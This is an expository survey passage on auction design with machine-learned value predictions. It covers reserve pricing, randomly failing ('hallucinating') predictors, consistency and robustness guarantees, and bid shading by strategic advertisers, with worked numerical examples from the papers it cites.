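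### Turning a bid prediction into a reserve

In *Revenue Optimization with Approximate Bid Predictions*, Muñoz Medina and Vassilvitskii (2017) show how to turn an ordinary bid predictor into reserves that account for this asymmetry. They consider one bid at a time, scale bids to lie between 0 and 1, and write η² for the predictor's mean squared error. Lost revenue is the average bid minus the average revenue.

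Their simplest method subtracts a fixed discount of η^(2/3) from every prediction. The platform then loses revenue in three ways:

- The predictions may be too low on average, which costs at most η.
- The discount itself costs at most η^(2/3).
- A prediction may exceed the bid by more than the discount, so that the sale fails. The probability of this is at most η² divided by the square of the discount, which is again η^(2/3), and a failed sale costs at most 1.

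The platform's total loss per auction is at most η + 2η^(2/3), where η is the typical error. The paper states a slightly looser bound. If the typical error is 0.01, the discount is about 0.046 and the platform loses at most about 0.10 per auction. A smaller discount would give up less revenue on each sale, but more sales would fail.

A single discount is wasteful if the model predicts some kinds of ad space much better than others. The main method therefore sorts past auctions into groups with similar predictions and sets each group's reserve at the price that would have earned the most in that group. A new auction gets the reserve of the group its prediction falls into. Suppose one group contains bids of 20, 48, 50, 52 and 55 cents. With a reserve of 48 cents, the ad space sells four times and earns $1.92, while with a reserve of 50 cents it sells three times and earns $1.50.

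With enough data, this method loses at most about (12Bη²)^(1/3) in revenue, where B is the average bid and η² is the mean squared error. For B = 0.5 and η = 0.01, the bound is 0.084, or 17 percent of the average bid. Halving the bound requires cutting the mean squared error to an eighth. *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020), a survey, notes that the guarantee compares revenue with the average value, not with the most that any seller could collect.

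Muñoz Medina and Vassilvitskii tested the method on ad exchange data for four publisher-advertiser pairs, with 100,000 auctions per pair. It earned up to 30 percent more on average than an earlier algorithm that searches directly for the reserves with the highest revenue. The fixed discount never did better than the groups. The tests kept past bids unchanged and don't show how much either method gains over having no reserve.

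Two models with the same mean squared error can also produce different revenue. Suppose values are uniform between 0 and 1, and one model is always off by 0.1, up or down with equal probability. A platform that subtracts 0.1 from each prediction to set its price makes every sale and earns 0.41 on average. Another model is exact 94 percent of the time and otherwise outputs a random number between 0 and 1. Its mean squared error is also 0.01, but a platform that charges the predicted values earns 0.48 on average.

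### Random failures

Lobel, Moreira and Mouchtaki (2025), in *Auction Design using Value Prediction with Hallucinations*, work out the best auction for models of this second kind. They posted the paper in February 2025 and later revised it substantially. In their model, each prediction equals the advertiser's value with probability 1 − q, and with probability q it is a "hallucination", an independent draw from the same distribution as the value. The platform knows q and the distribution, but it can't tell which predictions are hallucinations.

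After seeing a prediction s, the platform believes that the advertiser's value is s with probability 1 − q and an independent draw from the population distribution of values with probability q. Failed predictions follow the same distribution as true values, so an unusually high prediction is no more likely to be wrong than an ordinary one. Most computer science papers on auctions with predictions instead assume that an adversary chooses the incorrect predictions.

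### Why the platform has to disclose its predictions

In the model, the platform must tell advertisers what it has predicted. A reserve that depends on the prediction would reveal much of it anyway. An example adapted from Lobel and colleagues shows that the best auction would also be strange without this requirement.

A slot is worth $1 or $2 to an advertiser, with equal probability, and q is 1/2. The prediction then matches the true value three times in four. The platform keeps the prediction secret, asks the advertiser for its value, and always hands over the slot at these prices:

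| Advertiser's claim | Secret prediction is $1 | Secret prediction is $2 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | pays $0 | pays $4 |
| $2 | pays $5 | pays $1 |

A $1 advertiser pays an average of $1 if it reports its value honestly and $4 if it claims $2. A $2 advertiser pays an average of $2 if it is honest and $3 if it claims $1. Both do best by being honest, and the platform collects $1.50 on average, which is the entire welfare. A tiny discount would give advertisers a reason to take part. If the platform had to disclose the prediction, the most it could earn would be $1.25, by charging the predicted value. Without any prediction it would earn $1.

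Under this scheme, advertisers bet on a prediction that the platform keeps secret. An advertiser that reports its value honestly sometimes owes $4 for a slot worth $1 to it, and would refuse to take part if it saw the prediction first. Lobel and colleagues rule out such bets to isolate the effect of failed predictions. Their results therefore understate what a platform could earn if advertisers accepted this kind of contract.

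### Ignore, follow or cap

Suppose one advertiser wants the slot and values it at an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The platform sees a prediction s and sets a price p.

If p is at or below s, the advertiser buys whenever the prediction is right. If the prediction has failed, the advertiser buys with probability 1 − p. Expected revenue is

p × [(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] = p(1 − qp),

which rises until p reaches 1/(2q).

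If p is above s, the advertiser buys only if the prediction has failed and its true value is at least p. Expected revenue is then qp(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2, the best price without a prediction.

With q = 0.6, the best price above the prediction earns 0.6 × 1/4 = 0.15. Charging the prediction itself earns s(1 − 0.6s), which reaches 0.15 at s = 1/6. Revenue from prices at or below the prediction peaks at 1/1.2 = 5/6. The best price therefore depends on the prediction as follows:

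- Below 1/6, the platform ignores the prediction and charges 1/2. Even a correct prediction would bring in very little, so the platform bets that it is wrong.
- From 1/6 to 5/6, it follows the prediction and charges exactly that amount.
- Above 5/6, it caps the price at 5/6. A higher price would earn more from correct predictions but lose too many sales when they have failed.

For a prediction of 1, the cap earns 0.417 and charging the full prediction earns 0.40.

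In general, the platform ignores predictions below (1 − √(1 − q²))/(2q) and caps the price at 1/(2q). With q = 0.1, it ignores only predictions below about 0.025. The cap has no effect when q is 1/2 or less, because 1/(2q) is then at least the highest possible value.

Other distributions can add a fourth range at the top, where the platform follows the prediction again. Suppose values are exponentially distributed with a mean of $1, so that high values are possible but rare, and q is 0.9. The platform charges $1 for predictions below about 52 cents, follows predictions from there up to $1.50, and then caps the price. If the prediction is $5, the capped price earns about 45 cents, while a price of $5 earns about 53 cents. Of that, 50 cents comes from the one prediction in ten that is right, and 3 cents comes from failed predictions where the value still exceeds $5. The first version of the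 paper had only three ranges.

The cap protects sales to advertisers whose predictions have failed, but those sales bring in limited revenue. The gain from a correct prediction grows with the prediction, so above about $3.67 in this example, the seller earns more by dropping the cap. With uniform values, no prediction is high enough to justify dropping it. Some less regular distributions produce five or more ranges, with a second cap.

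### If the platform doesn't know how often predictions fail

A platform may have only a rough idea of q, so Lobel and colleagues also find the price that minimizes worst-case regret, which is the most revenue the platform could lose compared with charging the best price for the true q. When values are uniformly distributed, the platform ignores predictions below about 0.13 and sets the price equal to predictions between that and 1/2. For a higher prediction s, it charges √(s − 1/4), so a prediction of 1 leads to a price of about 0.87.

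The cap now rises with the prediction, and the platform never returns to following the prediction fully, because it can't rule out that every prediction is a failure. In numerical tests, assuming that q is 1/2 worked well whatever the true rate. Moderate errors in q did little harm.

### Who gains from the pricing rule

The paper studies revenue only, but its model also determines welfare. With one advertiser, uniform values and q = 0.6, the averages are:

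| Price | Welfare | Revenue | Advertiser's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Always 1/2 | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| Always the prediction | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Ignore, follow or cap | 0.390 | 0.313 | 0.077 |

Compared with a fixed reserve of 1/2, the optimal rule raises revenue by 25 percent and welfare by 4 percent, while the advertiser's surplus falls by 38 percent. Welfare rises because predictions between 1/6 and 1/2 lower the price and allow sales that the fixed reserve would block, which adds 0.057 to welfare. Predictions above 1/2 raise the price, which blocks some sales when the prediction is unrelated to the true value and reduces welfare by 0.043.

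Charging the raw prediction would create slightly more welfare than the optimal rule, because the optimal rule ignores low predictions. If an advertiser's predicted value is 0.1 and the slot really is worth 0.1 to it, the optimal rule still charges 1/2 and the advertiser doesn't buy. None of the rules that earn revenue creates as much welfare as having no reserve, because without one a sole advertiser always gets the slot.

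Predictions can also lower welfare relative to the best fixed price. If values are uniformly distributed between 1 and 2, a platform without predictions charges 1 and always sells, so welfare is 1.5 and revenue is 1. If the platform has predictions and 60 percent of them are unrelated to the true value (q = 0.6), it sets the price equal to the prediction, up to a cap of 4/3. Revenue rises by 6 percent to 1.06, but welfare falls by 13 percent to 1.31 because some advertisers face a price above their value. With exact predictions, welfare would stay at 1.5 and the platform would receive all of it.

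The effect on welfare therefore depends largely on how many sales the platform's fixed reserve was already preventing. Predictions can let some advertisers back in if that reserve excludes many of them, but if it excludes almost none, failed predictions mainly prevent sales that would otherwise have happened. The advertiser ends up worse off in both examples.

### A safety margin for small errors

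Even when a model works, its predictions are seldom exactly right, so the revised paper adds a small random error, with a typical size of σ, to the informative predictions. Half of these predictions are then slightly above the true value, and a platform that uses them as reserve prices loses those sales, however small the error is.

Take q = 0.6, a prediction of 0.5 and σ = 0.01. With exact informative predictions, charging 0.5 earns 0.35. The small error cuts this to 0.25. The remedy is to subtract a safety margin from the price wherever the platform would otherwise follow the prediction. For values between 0 and b, Lobel and colleagues use a margin of

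σ × √(2 ln(b/σ)),

which here is about 0.03, or three times the typical error. The price falls to 0.47, almost every advertiser with an informative prediction buys, and revenue recovers to about 0.34. For a wide class of distributions, they prove that the remaining loss disappears as σ shrinks. In their simulations, a margin tuned to each case brought revenue to within 10 to 15 percent of the best possible.

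The margin resembles the discount used by Muñoz Medina and Vassilvitskii, but it covers only the small errors. If a platform based its discount on the overall mean squared error, a few very inaccurate predictions would make it lower every reserve price. For example, with q = 0.6 and uniform values, η is 0.32 and the discount, η^(2/3), is 0.46.

The best rule is different when a model makes small errors but never fails. The best reserve price is then above the prediction when the prediction is low and below it when the prediction is high, because extreme predictions are usually somewhat exaggerated. It never jumps back to the ordinary reserve when predictions are low. A platform therefore needs to know what kind of mistakes its model makes, as well as how large they are on average.

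### Why the best single-advertiser prices can fail in an auction

With several advertisers, the revenue-maximising auction still follows Myerson's rule of selling to the highest virtual value, but each prediction changes the virtual values. With uniform values, q = 0.6 and a prediction of 0.5, a bid just below 0.5 has a virtual value of −0.67. Bids from 0.5 to about 0.72 all have a virtual value of 0.43, and higher bids follow the usual formula, 2v − 1. An advertiser that bids exactly its predicted value can therefore beat a rival that bids more.

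Platforms may prefer something simpler, such as a second-price auction with eager reserves, which removes every bidder whose bid is below its reserve before picking the winner. When predictions rarely fail, giving each advertiser the reserve that would be best if it were the only bidder often earns less than using the raw predictions as reserves.

The cap is the problem. It protects the platform against ending up with no sale, but with several advertisers, somebody else may buy the slot. Suppose q = 0.6 and the predictions for two advertisers are 1 and 0.5. The best prices for each alone are 5/6 and 0.5. The platform earns more if it removes the cap on the first:

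| Reserves | Welfare | Revenue | Advertisers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| 5/6 and 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| 1 and 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.05 |

With a reserve of 1, the first advertiser takes part only if its prediction is right. If that advertiser drops out, the platform can still expect 0.35 from the second, so it loses much less revenue than it would with only one advertiser. But the extra revenue is small, and the platform gets it by turning away an advertiser who often values the slot more than the winner does.

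Lobel and colleagues therefore remove the cap for the k advertisers with the highest predictions and keep the single-advertiser prices for everyone else. Low predictions still get the ordinary reserve. For two advertisers with the same value distribution and failure rate, they prove that removing the cap for the higher prediction earns at least as much as using both raw predictions as reserves. When failures are common, keeping all the caps can be better, so the platform chooses k based on q.

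They simulated auctions with two advertisers and compared this design with the better of two simple alternatives, ignoring the predictions or using them all as reserves. With heavy-tailed (lognormal) values, the corrected design always earned at least about 98 percent of the optimal auction's revenue. In the most heavy-tailed case, the better alternative earned about 82 percent, so the corrected design earned 15 to 20 percent more. Both alternatives do badly there because a high prediction may indicate an extremely valuable sale or be badly wrong. With values concentrated near the top of their range, the corrected design earned only slightly more than the better alternative.

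The corrected design also needs the safety margin because of small prediction errors. Without the margin, revenue fell to between 56 and 70 percent of the optimum for heavy-tailed values at the worst failure rate. With a tuned margin, revenue stayed above 97 percent for these values and at 90 percent or more in every simulation. These figures assume that the platform knows q and the value distribution, and that advertisers' bids do not affect later predictions.

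### Admitting only advertisers with high predictions

A platform could also use predictions to decide who may bid. *The Role of Prescreening in Auctions with Predictions* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies a seller that admits only the n bidders with the highest predictions and sets no reserve. As in Lobel and colleagues' work, some predictions are randomly unrelated to the bidder's true value, but here the seller keeps the predictions secret and bidders learn only who was admitted.

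Excluding bidders never raises revenue in a second-price auction, because the admitted bidders still bid their true values and revenue is the second-highest of those values. With three advertisers, uniform values and q = 0.6, admitting only two cuts revenue from 0.50 to 0.39 and welfare from 0.75 to 0.71. With perfect predictions, revenue would stay at 0.50 because the two advertisers with the highest values would always be admitted.

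Sun and colleagues prove that using predictions to limit who may bid in a first-price auction doesn't make the admitted bidders compete harder. If the predictions are perfect, the excluded bidders would never have been anyone's strongest rival, so the others bid as before. If the predictions can fail, the seller sometimes excludes a strong bidder, so every admitted bidder can bid less.

The result reverses in all-pay auctions, where losers pay their bids too. A bidder with fewer rivals is more likely to win and is therefore willing to spend more. In one example with seven bidders and perfect predictions, admitting only two raises revenue by 31 percent. Ad auctions charge only the winners, so an ad platform with no reserve earns the most by letting everyone bid.

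## Auctions with guarantees even when the predictions are wrong

A platform can use the reserve prices that Lobel and colleagues recommend only if it knows how advertisers' values are distributed and at least roughly how often its predictions fail. It may know neither, for example when it opens a new market. Computer scientists have therefore designed auctions whose guarantees hold for any values and any predictions.

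Researchers judge an auction that uses predictions by its consistency and its robustness. Both are shares of a benchmark, such as the highest value among the bidders. Consistency is the share the auction guarantees when the prediction is right, and robustness is the share it guarantees however wrong the prediction is. An auction that always charges the predicted highest value has a revenue consistency of 100 percent but a robustness of zero, because it loses the sale if the prediction is even one cent too high.

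Unlike the model with randomly wrong predictions, this approach covers systematic errors, such as overestimating the values of the advertisers who would have paid the most. But an auction designed for the worst case often earns much less in ordinary cases.

### One slot and a predicted value for each advertiser

If the seller has no predictions and knows only that every value lies between $1 and $100, no deterministic truthful auction can guarantee revenue of more than 1 percent of the highest value. When two advertisers both value the slot at $1, the seller can earn revenue only by selling it to one of them for at most $1. The winner's price can't depend on its own bid, so the same advertiser would still pay at most $1 if its value were $100.

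*Mechanism Design with Predictions* (Xu and Lu, 2022) uses a predicted value for each advertiser to set reserve prices in a second-price auction. The advertiser with the highest prediction gets a reserve equal to that prediction divided by a safety factor k. In some cases, other advertisers with fairly high predictions get a reserve equal to the highest prediction divided by k². These are eager reserves, set before any bids arrive, so the auction stays truthful.

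With k = 2, the seller earns at least half of the highest value if the predictions are exact, a third if the worst prediction is off by a factor of 1.5, and a quarter if it is off by a factor of 2. In all three cases, the advertiser with the highest prediction meets its reserve, so the price can't fall below that reserve.

When a prediction is off by slightly more than a factor of 2, the guarantee drops to about 2 percent of the highest value. Suppose the predictions for two advertisers are $100 and $1. To guarantee half of the highest value when the predictions are right, the auction must charge the first advertiser at least $50. If that advertiser's true value is $49, it doesn't buy, and the seller gets at most $1 from the other one. Xu and Lu prove that every truthful auction without random choices has such a drop. A larger k allows for larger errors but lowers the guarantee when the predictions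 are exact.

The platform can't avoid the drop by checking the predictions against the bids and returning to a plain second-price auction when they disagree. The advertiser with a value of $100 would then bid $99 to make its prediction look wrong, and would pay $1 instead of $50.

### A random reserve price

Randomizing the auction allows a much better revenue guarantee. *Randomized learning-augmented auctions with revenue guarantees* (Caragiannis and Kalantzis, 2024) presents an auction that needs only a prediction of the highest value, not of which bidder has it. Only the highest bidder can win, and a bidder's chance of winning never falls as its bid rises. Myerson showed that such a rule is truthful with the right payments.

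With a single bidder, the auction is equivalent to drawing a reserve price at random before the bid arrives. If the predicted value is $100 and the seller wants a consistency of 50 percent, the reserve is

- $100 with probability 39 percent,
- $1 with probability 11 percent,
- between $1 and $100 with probability 50 percent, where a price between $10 and $20 is as likely as one between $20 and $40.

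An advertiser with a value of $100 always buys and pays $50 on average. One with a value of $20 buys 43 percent of the time and pays an average of $2.17 per auction, or 11 percent of its value. That share is the same for every value below $100, so the robustness is 11 percent.

Write c for consistency, r for robustness, s for the prediction and H for the highest possible value, with the lowest set to 1. Caragiannis and Kalantzis prove that an auction of this kind, which treats all bidders alike, exists exactly when

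c + r × ln(max(s, Hr/c)) ≤ 1.

In the example, s and H are both 100, so the condition is c + r × ln 100 ≤ 1. To earn a share r from every possible value, the seller has to spread the probability of its reserve price over the whole range from $1 to $100. A wider range leaves less probability for a reserve at the predicted value. If values could reach $10,000 and the prediction were also $10,000, a consistency of 50 percent would limit robustness to about 5 percent.

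Without a prediction, the best possible guarantee for values between $1 and $100 is 1/(1 + ln 100), or 18 percent. Using the prediction raises the guarantee to 50 percent when the prediction is right and lowers it to 11 percent when the prediction is wrong.

These guarantees can cost a seller a lot of revenue if the seller knows something about the distribution of bidder values. Suppose a single advertiser's value is uniformly distributed between $1 and $100. A seller who knows this can charge $50 and earn about $25 on average, while the auction that guarantees 18 percent of any value earns about $9 on average.

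The auction can also earn much less than a plain second-price auction when the top two bids are close. With bids of $20 and $19 and a prediction of $100, it leaves the slot unsold 89 percent of the time and earns $2.17 on average, while a plain second-price auction earns $19. A second-price auction with the random reserve above would offer the same guarantees and earn about $8.25 on average here, but it would still leave the slot unsold more than half the time.

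The guarantee of 50 percent also disappears as soon as the prediction is slightly off. Caragiannis and Kalantzis describe other auctions whose guarantees decline gradually as the error grows. One of them earns at least 24 percent of the highest value when the prediction is exact, 16 percent when it is off by a factor of 2, and 4 percent when it is off by a factor of 10. These guarantees hold no matter how high values can go.

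### Protecting welfare as well as revenue

Balcan, Prasad and Sandholm (2023), in *Bicriteria Multidimensional Mechanism Design with Side Information*, consider welfare and revenue together. For one slot, their auction modifies the second-price auction by using predictions to raise the winner's price. It draws the price at random from a list that starts at the second-highest bid and rises towards the predicted value.

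Suppose the platform predicts that the highest bidder's value is at least $10, and the second-highest bid is $2. If the list of possible prices starts at $2, and each step halves the remaining gap to $10 until the price is $1 below the prediction, the possible prices are $2, $6, $8 and $9, all equally likely. If the price is above the highest bid, the slot stays empty.

| Winner's true value | Chance of a sale | Average revenue | Revenue without predictions |
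|---|---|---|---|
| $9 or more | 100% | $6.25 | $2 |
| $8.50 | 75% | $4.00 | $2 |
| $7 | 50% | $2.00 | $2 |
| $3 | 25% | $0.50 | $2 |

The auction is truthful because the list of prices depends on the prediction and the rival bids, not on the winner's own bid. Predictions that are exact or too low never reduce welfare. If a prediction is too high, the lowest of the four prices still guarantees a quarter of the plain auction's welfare and revenue. A longer list that ends closer to the prediction earns more when the prediction is right, but lowers this guarantee.

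A simpler auction has better consistency here. It ignores the predictions 20 percent of the time and otherwise charges the predicted value. In the example, where the prediction is $10, it earns $8.40 on average if the winner's value is exactly $10, but only 40 cents if the value is $9.99, because the slot then goes unsold 80 percent of the time. Balcan and colleagues therefore consider high consistency and robustness trivial to achieve, and aim for auctions that still do well when predictions are slightly wrong.

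The method also works for selling several different items at once. In that setting, a prediction can raise revenue even if it is wrong about which items a bidder wants, because it only has to estimate how much the bidder adds to total welfare.

All these auctions use predictions to collect more from bidders. If the designer wants to maximise the bidders' surplus instead, even a perfect prediction of the highest value helps little, because the designer still needs payments to find out who has that value. *Knowing Who, Not How Much* (Goldner, Mohan and Tsilivis, 2026) shows that predicting which bidder has the highest value works much better. When that prediction is right, the paper's method guarantees bidders a fixed share of the highest value, however many take part.

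### When the seller can serve everyone

A seller of software licences or streaming subscriptions can serve any number of buyers, so it can learn a price from the bids without assuming a distribution of values. One prior-free auction does this by splitting the bidders at random into two groups, finding the single price that would raise the most revenue from each group, and offering that price to the other group. Nobody's bid affects their own price, so the auction is truthful.

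Suppose four bidders have values of $100, $8, $5 and $4. The best single price is $100, which earns $100 from one buyer. If at least two bidders have to buy, the best single price earns only $16. Prior-free auctions can guarantee a fixed share of only the second amount, because nobody could tell from the other three bids that someone would pay $100. The best possible prior-free auction guarantees at least 41 percent (1/2.42) of that amount for any number of bidders.

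Lu, Wan and Zhang (2023), in *Competitive Auctions with Imperfect Predictions*, add a predicted value for every bidder. Their auction chooses at random between two methods:

- With probability 55 percent, it looks at each bidder in turn and compares everyone else's bids with their predictions. If all of these match, it offers the bidder its own predicted value as the price. If any differ, the bidder gets its price from the best prior-free auction.
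- With probability 45 percent, it offers every bidder its predicted value.

A bidder can't gain by making its own prediction look wrong, because that changes only the prices other bidders face. If all predictions are right, both methods collect every bidder's full value, a total of $117 in the example. If two or more are wrong, everyone faces the prior-free auction under the first method. If exactly one is wrong, the first method mixes both kinds of prices and may earn little. But under the second method, the other bidders still pay their full values, which add up to at least half of the two-buyer benchmark.

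The auction therefore has a consistency of 100 percent and a robustness of 1/4.42, or 23 percent. Lu and colleagues also prove that no truthful auction with full consistency can have a robustness above a third, so its robustness must be lower than the 41 percent achievable without predictions.

Full consistency requires every prediction to be exact. With 100 bidders and a 99 percent chance that each prediction is exact, all of them are right only 37 percent of the time. Lu and colleagues also offer a version for a seller who can estimate the largest error. If that estimate is correct, this version still earns a fixed share of the total value, but the share is smaller when the estimated error is larger.

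### A single predicted price

A seller may find it easier to predict one good price than every bidder's value. Suppose one bidder always values a product at $1, and two others each value it at $1 or $1.40 with equal probability. Nobody can predict the other two values, but $1 is always the best single price because it sells to all three bidders and earns $3, while $1.40 sells to at most two and earns at most $2.80.

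*Auctions with Price Predictions* (Prasad, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows how best to use such a prediction when supply is unlimited. With probability α, the seller offers everyone the predicted price, and otherwise it runs the best prior-free auction. The combination is truthful because both methods are truthful and the seller chooses between them at random, without looking at the bids. Its consistency is α and its robustness is (1 − α)/λ, where λ is 2 for two bidders and rises towards 2.42 as the number of bidders grows.

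If the prediction is right, a seller who trusts it 80 percent of the time is guaranteed 80 percent of the most that any single price could earn. If it is wrong, the seller is guaranteed 0.2/2.42, or about 8 percent, of a different benchmark, which is the most that a single price could earn from at least two buyers.

In the example with four bidders, the auction earns at least $80 if the predicted price is $100. If the predicted price is $101, no bidder accepts it, and the seller is guaranteed only $1.43, about 9 percent of $16 (λ is 2.24 for four bidders).

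Prasad and colleagues prove that no other truthful way of using the predicted price can do better, because every such auction satisfies

consistency + λ × robustness ≤ 1.

They define truthfulness strictly here, so that bidding one's true value must be best for every outcome of the auction's random choices.

The proof uses values for which a bidder accepts any price p above $1 with probability 1/p. Every such price earns $1 on average, so no prices can earn more than an average of $1 per bidder. A robustness of r accounts for λr of this dollar, from cases where all values are low, and a consistency of c accounts for another c, from the rare cases where one bidder has a very high value and the prediction is right. Full consistency therefore leaves no robustness, whereas an auction with predictions of every bidder's value can combine full consistency with a robustness of 23 percent.

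The proof also extends to predictions that are slightly too high. An auction that reaches the limit can protect against them only by giving up some consistency or robustness. A seller can get this protection by offering a randomly discounted price. In the table, the seller runs the prior-free auction 20 percent of the time and uses one of three prices otherwise. The percentages are guaranteed shares of the best single-price revenue. The prior-free auction adds about 8 percent of the two-buyer benchmark to these guarantees.

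| Price offered | Prediction exact | 10% too high | Twice the best price | Half the best price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The predicted price | 80% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Highest of four random draws between zero and the predicted price | 64% | 44% | 4% | 32% |
| One random draw between zero and the predicted price | 40% | 36% | 20% | 20% |

The single draw halves the guarantee when the prediction is exact. Prasad and colleagues show that no smaller loss is possible if the seller wants the guarantee to fall only in proportion to the error, whether the prediction is too high or too low.

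### What carries over to ad auctions

The single-item auctions apply directly to a single ad slot. A random outcome also matters less to an advertiser in thousands of auctions a day than to someone bidding once. But a large platform usually has enough past bids to estimate how values are distributed, and on popular keywords an auction designed for the worst case would probably give up too much revenue. Such an auction makes more sense where data are scarce. In Yahoo's experiment, estimated reserve prices lowered revenue on keywords with fewer than 10 searches a day.

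The formula for a single predicted price does not carry over, because a platform can't sell the same slot to every advertiser willing to pay. Prasad and colleagues leave limited supply as an open question. A platform can still ignore the prediction at random. With one slot, the simple auction that Balcan and colleagues describe does this, running a plain second-price auction when it ignores the prediction.

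The results of Lu and colleagues carry over in part. With a fixed number of identical slots, their auction still achieves full consistency and a robustness of 23 percent, measured against the revenue from the best single price that at least two winners would pay. Goldner and colleagues point out that this benchmark doesn't apply to a single item. Slots on a search page also aren't identical, since some bring more clicks than others. For a much broader class of limits on who can win, Lu and colleagues' guarantee falls to about 7 percent of a related benchmark.

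All these guarantees assume that bidders maximise value minus payment, so they don't cover autobidders with spending targets. They also assume that a bidder can't influence its own prediction. That is reasonable for a single auction, but advertisers bid repeatedly, and if a platform trains its model on their bids, they have a reason to bid less today.

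## Predictions trained on an advertiser's own bids

A second-price auction is truthful because the winner's bid doesn't set the price the winner pays. But if the platform trains its value predictions on past bids, an advertiser's bid affects what it pays in later auctions. The series of auctions is then no longer truthful, even though each auction may still be truthful on its own.

Suppose an advertiser with value v takes part in two rounds. In the first round it faces one rival, whose value and bid are uniform between 0 and 1. In the second it is alone, and the platform charges it γ times its first bid. The advertiser counts a dollar of second-round profit as δ dollars today, with δ between 0 and 1. If it bids b in the first round, its total payoff is

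vb − b²/2 + δ(v − γb).

Raising the bid slightly wins extra auctions worth v − b and costs δγ in a higher future price. The best first bid is therefore v − δγ, or zero if that is negative.

With v = 0.8, δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.8, the advertiser bids 0.4, half its value:

| Second-round price | First bid | Advertiser's payoff | First-round welfare | Revenue, both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (no prediction) | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
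| Learned, truthful first bid | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 1.12 |
| Learned, best first bid | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.64 |

Shading raises the advertiser's payoff from 0.40 to 0.48. First-round welfare falls by 0.08 because the rival now wins when its value is between 0.4 and 0.8, even though the slot is worth more to the advertiser. The platform still earns more than it would without predictions, but shading cuts that gain from 0.64 to 0.16.

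The platform would earn more here if it charged a smaller share of the bid. With γ = 0.56, the advertiser shades less and revenue is 0.68. If the advertiser doesn't discount the future at all (δ = 1) and γ is 0.8, it bids zero in the first round and the platform earns nothing in either round. For any δ above about 0.64, the platform earns less by learning at γ = 0.8 than by not learning.

### Patient and impatient buyers

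In *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013) study the same problem over many rounds. They consider a single buyer because many display auctions attract only one bidder, and the reserve alone then sets the price. The seller announces how it will set prices, and the buyer responds in whatever way earns it the most.

Ordinary learning algorithms are designed to earn nearly as much as the best fixed price would have earned from the buyer's actual decisions. That is a poor standard here. If the buyer refuses every price above 1 cent, the best fixed price is 1 cent, and an algorithm that quickly learns to charge 1 cent meets this standard. Amin and colleagues instead compare the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would earn from a truthful buyer, and call the shortfall strategic regret.

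One algorithm starts at a price of $1, cuts it by a fixed percentage after every rejection, and never raises it. Suppose there are 10,000 rounds, each cut is about 1 percent, and the buyer always values the slot at 80 cents. The buyer's best plan is to reject until the price is low enough and then accept every time.

| Buyer | Price it waits for | Seller's share of the maximum revenue |
|---|---|---|
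| Truthful | 80 cents | 99% |
| δ = 0.9 per round | 73 cents | 91% |
| δ = 0.99 per round | 40 cents | 50% |
| δ = 1 | under 1 cent | 1% |

A longer series of auctions helps the seller if the buyer is impatient. With a million rounds and price cuts of 0.1 percent, the buyer with δ = 0.99 accepts a price of 73 cents, because waiting for the same reduction takes ten times as long. Amin and colleagues prove that the share of revenue lost to an impatient buyer with a fixed value shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. They also prove that no algorithm can achieve this against a buyer who doesn't discount future gains.

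When the buyer's value varies from round to round, one proposal is to split each phase into two parts. In the first, the seller tries each possible price for a while. In the second, it charges the most profitable of those prices and doesn't use the buyer's decisions to set later ones, so the buyer has no reason to lie. Lying in the first part makes the buyer miss profitable purchases, and it misses more of them the longer that part lasts.

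Amin and colleagues argue that advertisers are less patient than sellers. The value of showing someone an ad falls quickly after they look at the product, as does the value of advertising a film after it opens. Deng, Lahaie and colleagues (2021), in *Revenue-Incentive Tradeoffs in Dynamic Reserve Pricing*, think large advertisers probably care as much about later auctions as about the current one. Their view seems more realistic for a steady advertiser, because with 1,000 auctions a day and a discount factor of δ = 0.99 per auction, a dollar of profit tomorrow would be worth less than a hundredth of a cent today.

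A seller facing several impatient bidders can deal with them one at a time. *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders* (Drutsa, 2019) presents an algorithm that sets a prohibitively high reserve for all but one bidder in each round and gradually drops bidders who can't have the highest value. The total loss over T rounds grows extremely slowly, in proportion to log log T. But the method assumes that each bidder's value never changes, and it removes competition within each round.

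### Shading that cancels the reserve

*Explicit shading strategies for repeated truthful auctions* (Abeille, Calauzenes and colleagues, 2018) studies the case where every advertiser shades its bids. In the model, the platform observes the distribution of each advertiser's bids, treats the bids as values, and runs Myerson's optimal auction. Advertisers know this and don't discount the future.

If two advertisers have values uniform between 0 and 1 and bid truthfully, the platform sets a reserve of 1/2. In the symmetric equilibrium, an advertiser with value v instead bids (1 + v)/4, so bids are uniform between 1/4 and 1/2. The best reserve against such bids is 1/4, which excludes no one. The advertiser with the higher value always wins and pays its rival's bid.

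| Two advertisers | Welfare | Revenue | Advertisers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reserve, truthful bids | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Learned reserve, truthful bids | 7/12 | 5/12 | 1/6 |
| Learned reserve, equilibrium bids | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Shading therefore restores the outcome of a second-price auction without reserves. Abeille and colleagues prove this for any number of advertisers whose values are drawn independently from the same distribution. Unlike in the two-round example, shading restores welfare here, because all advertisers distort their bids in the same way and the one with the highest value still bids the most.

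In equilibrium, an advertiser with a value of 0.1 bids 0.275 and sometimes wins at a loss. These high bids for low-value slots narrow the bid distribution, which convinces the platform that it has no reason to exclude low bidders.

If only one of the two advertisers is strategic, the platform does worse. Suppose that advertiser multiplies all its values by a tiny number before bidding. The platform concludes that the advertiser places almost no value on its slots and sets it a tiny reserve. The advertiser now wins only when its own value is above 1/2 and its rival bids below the rival's reserve. This happens a quarter of the time, but the advertiser pays almost nothing when it wins, so its expected payoff rises from 0.08 to 0.19. Revenue falls from 0.42 to 0.25, below the 0.33 that an auction without reserves would earn.

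The incentive to shade bids shrinks with more bidders, because rivals' bids then set most prices. Abeille and colleagues, most of whom worked at the ad-buying company Criteo, recommend first-price auctions with no reserve price, or at least with a reserve price that is the same for all bidders and doesn't change with their bids.

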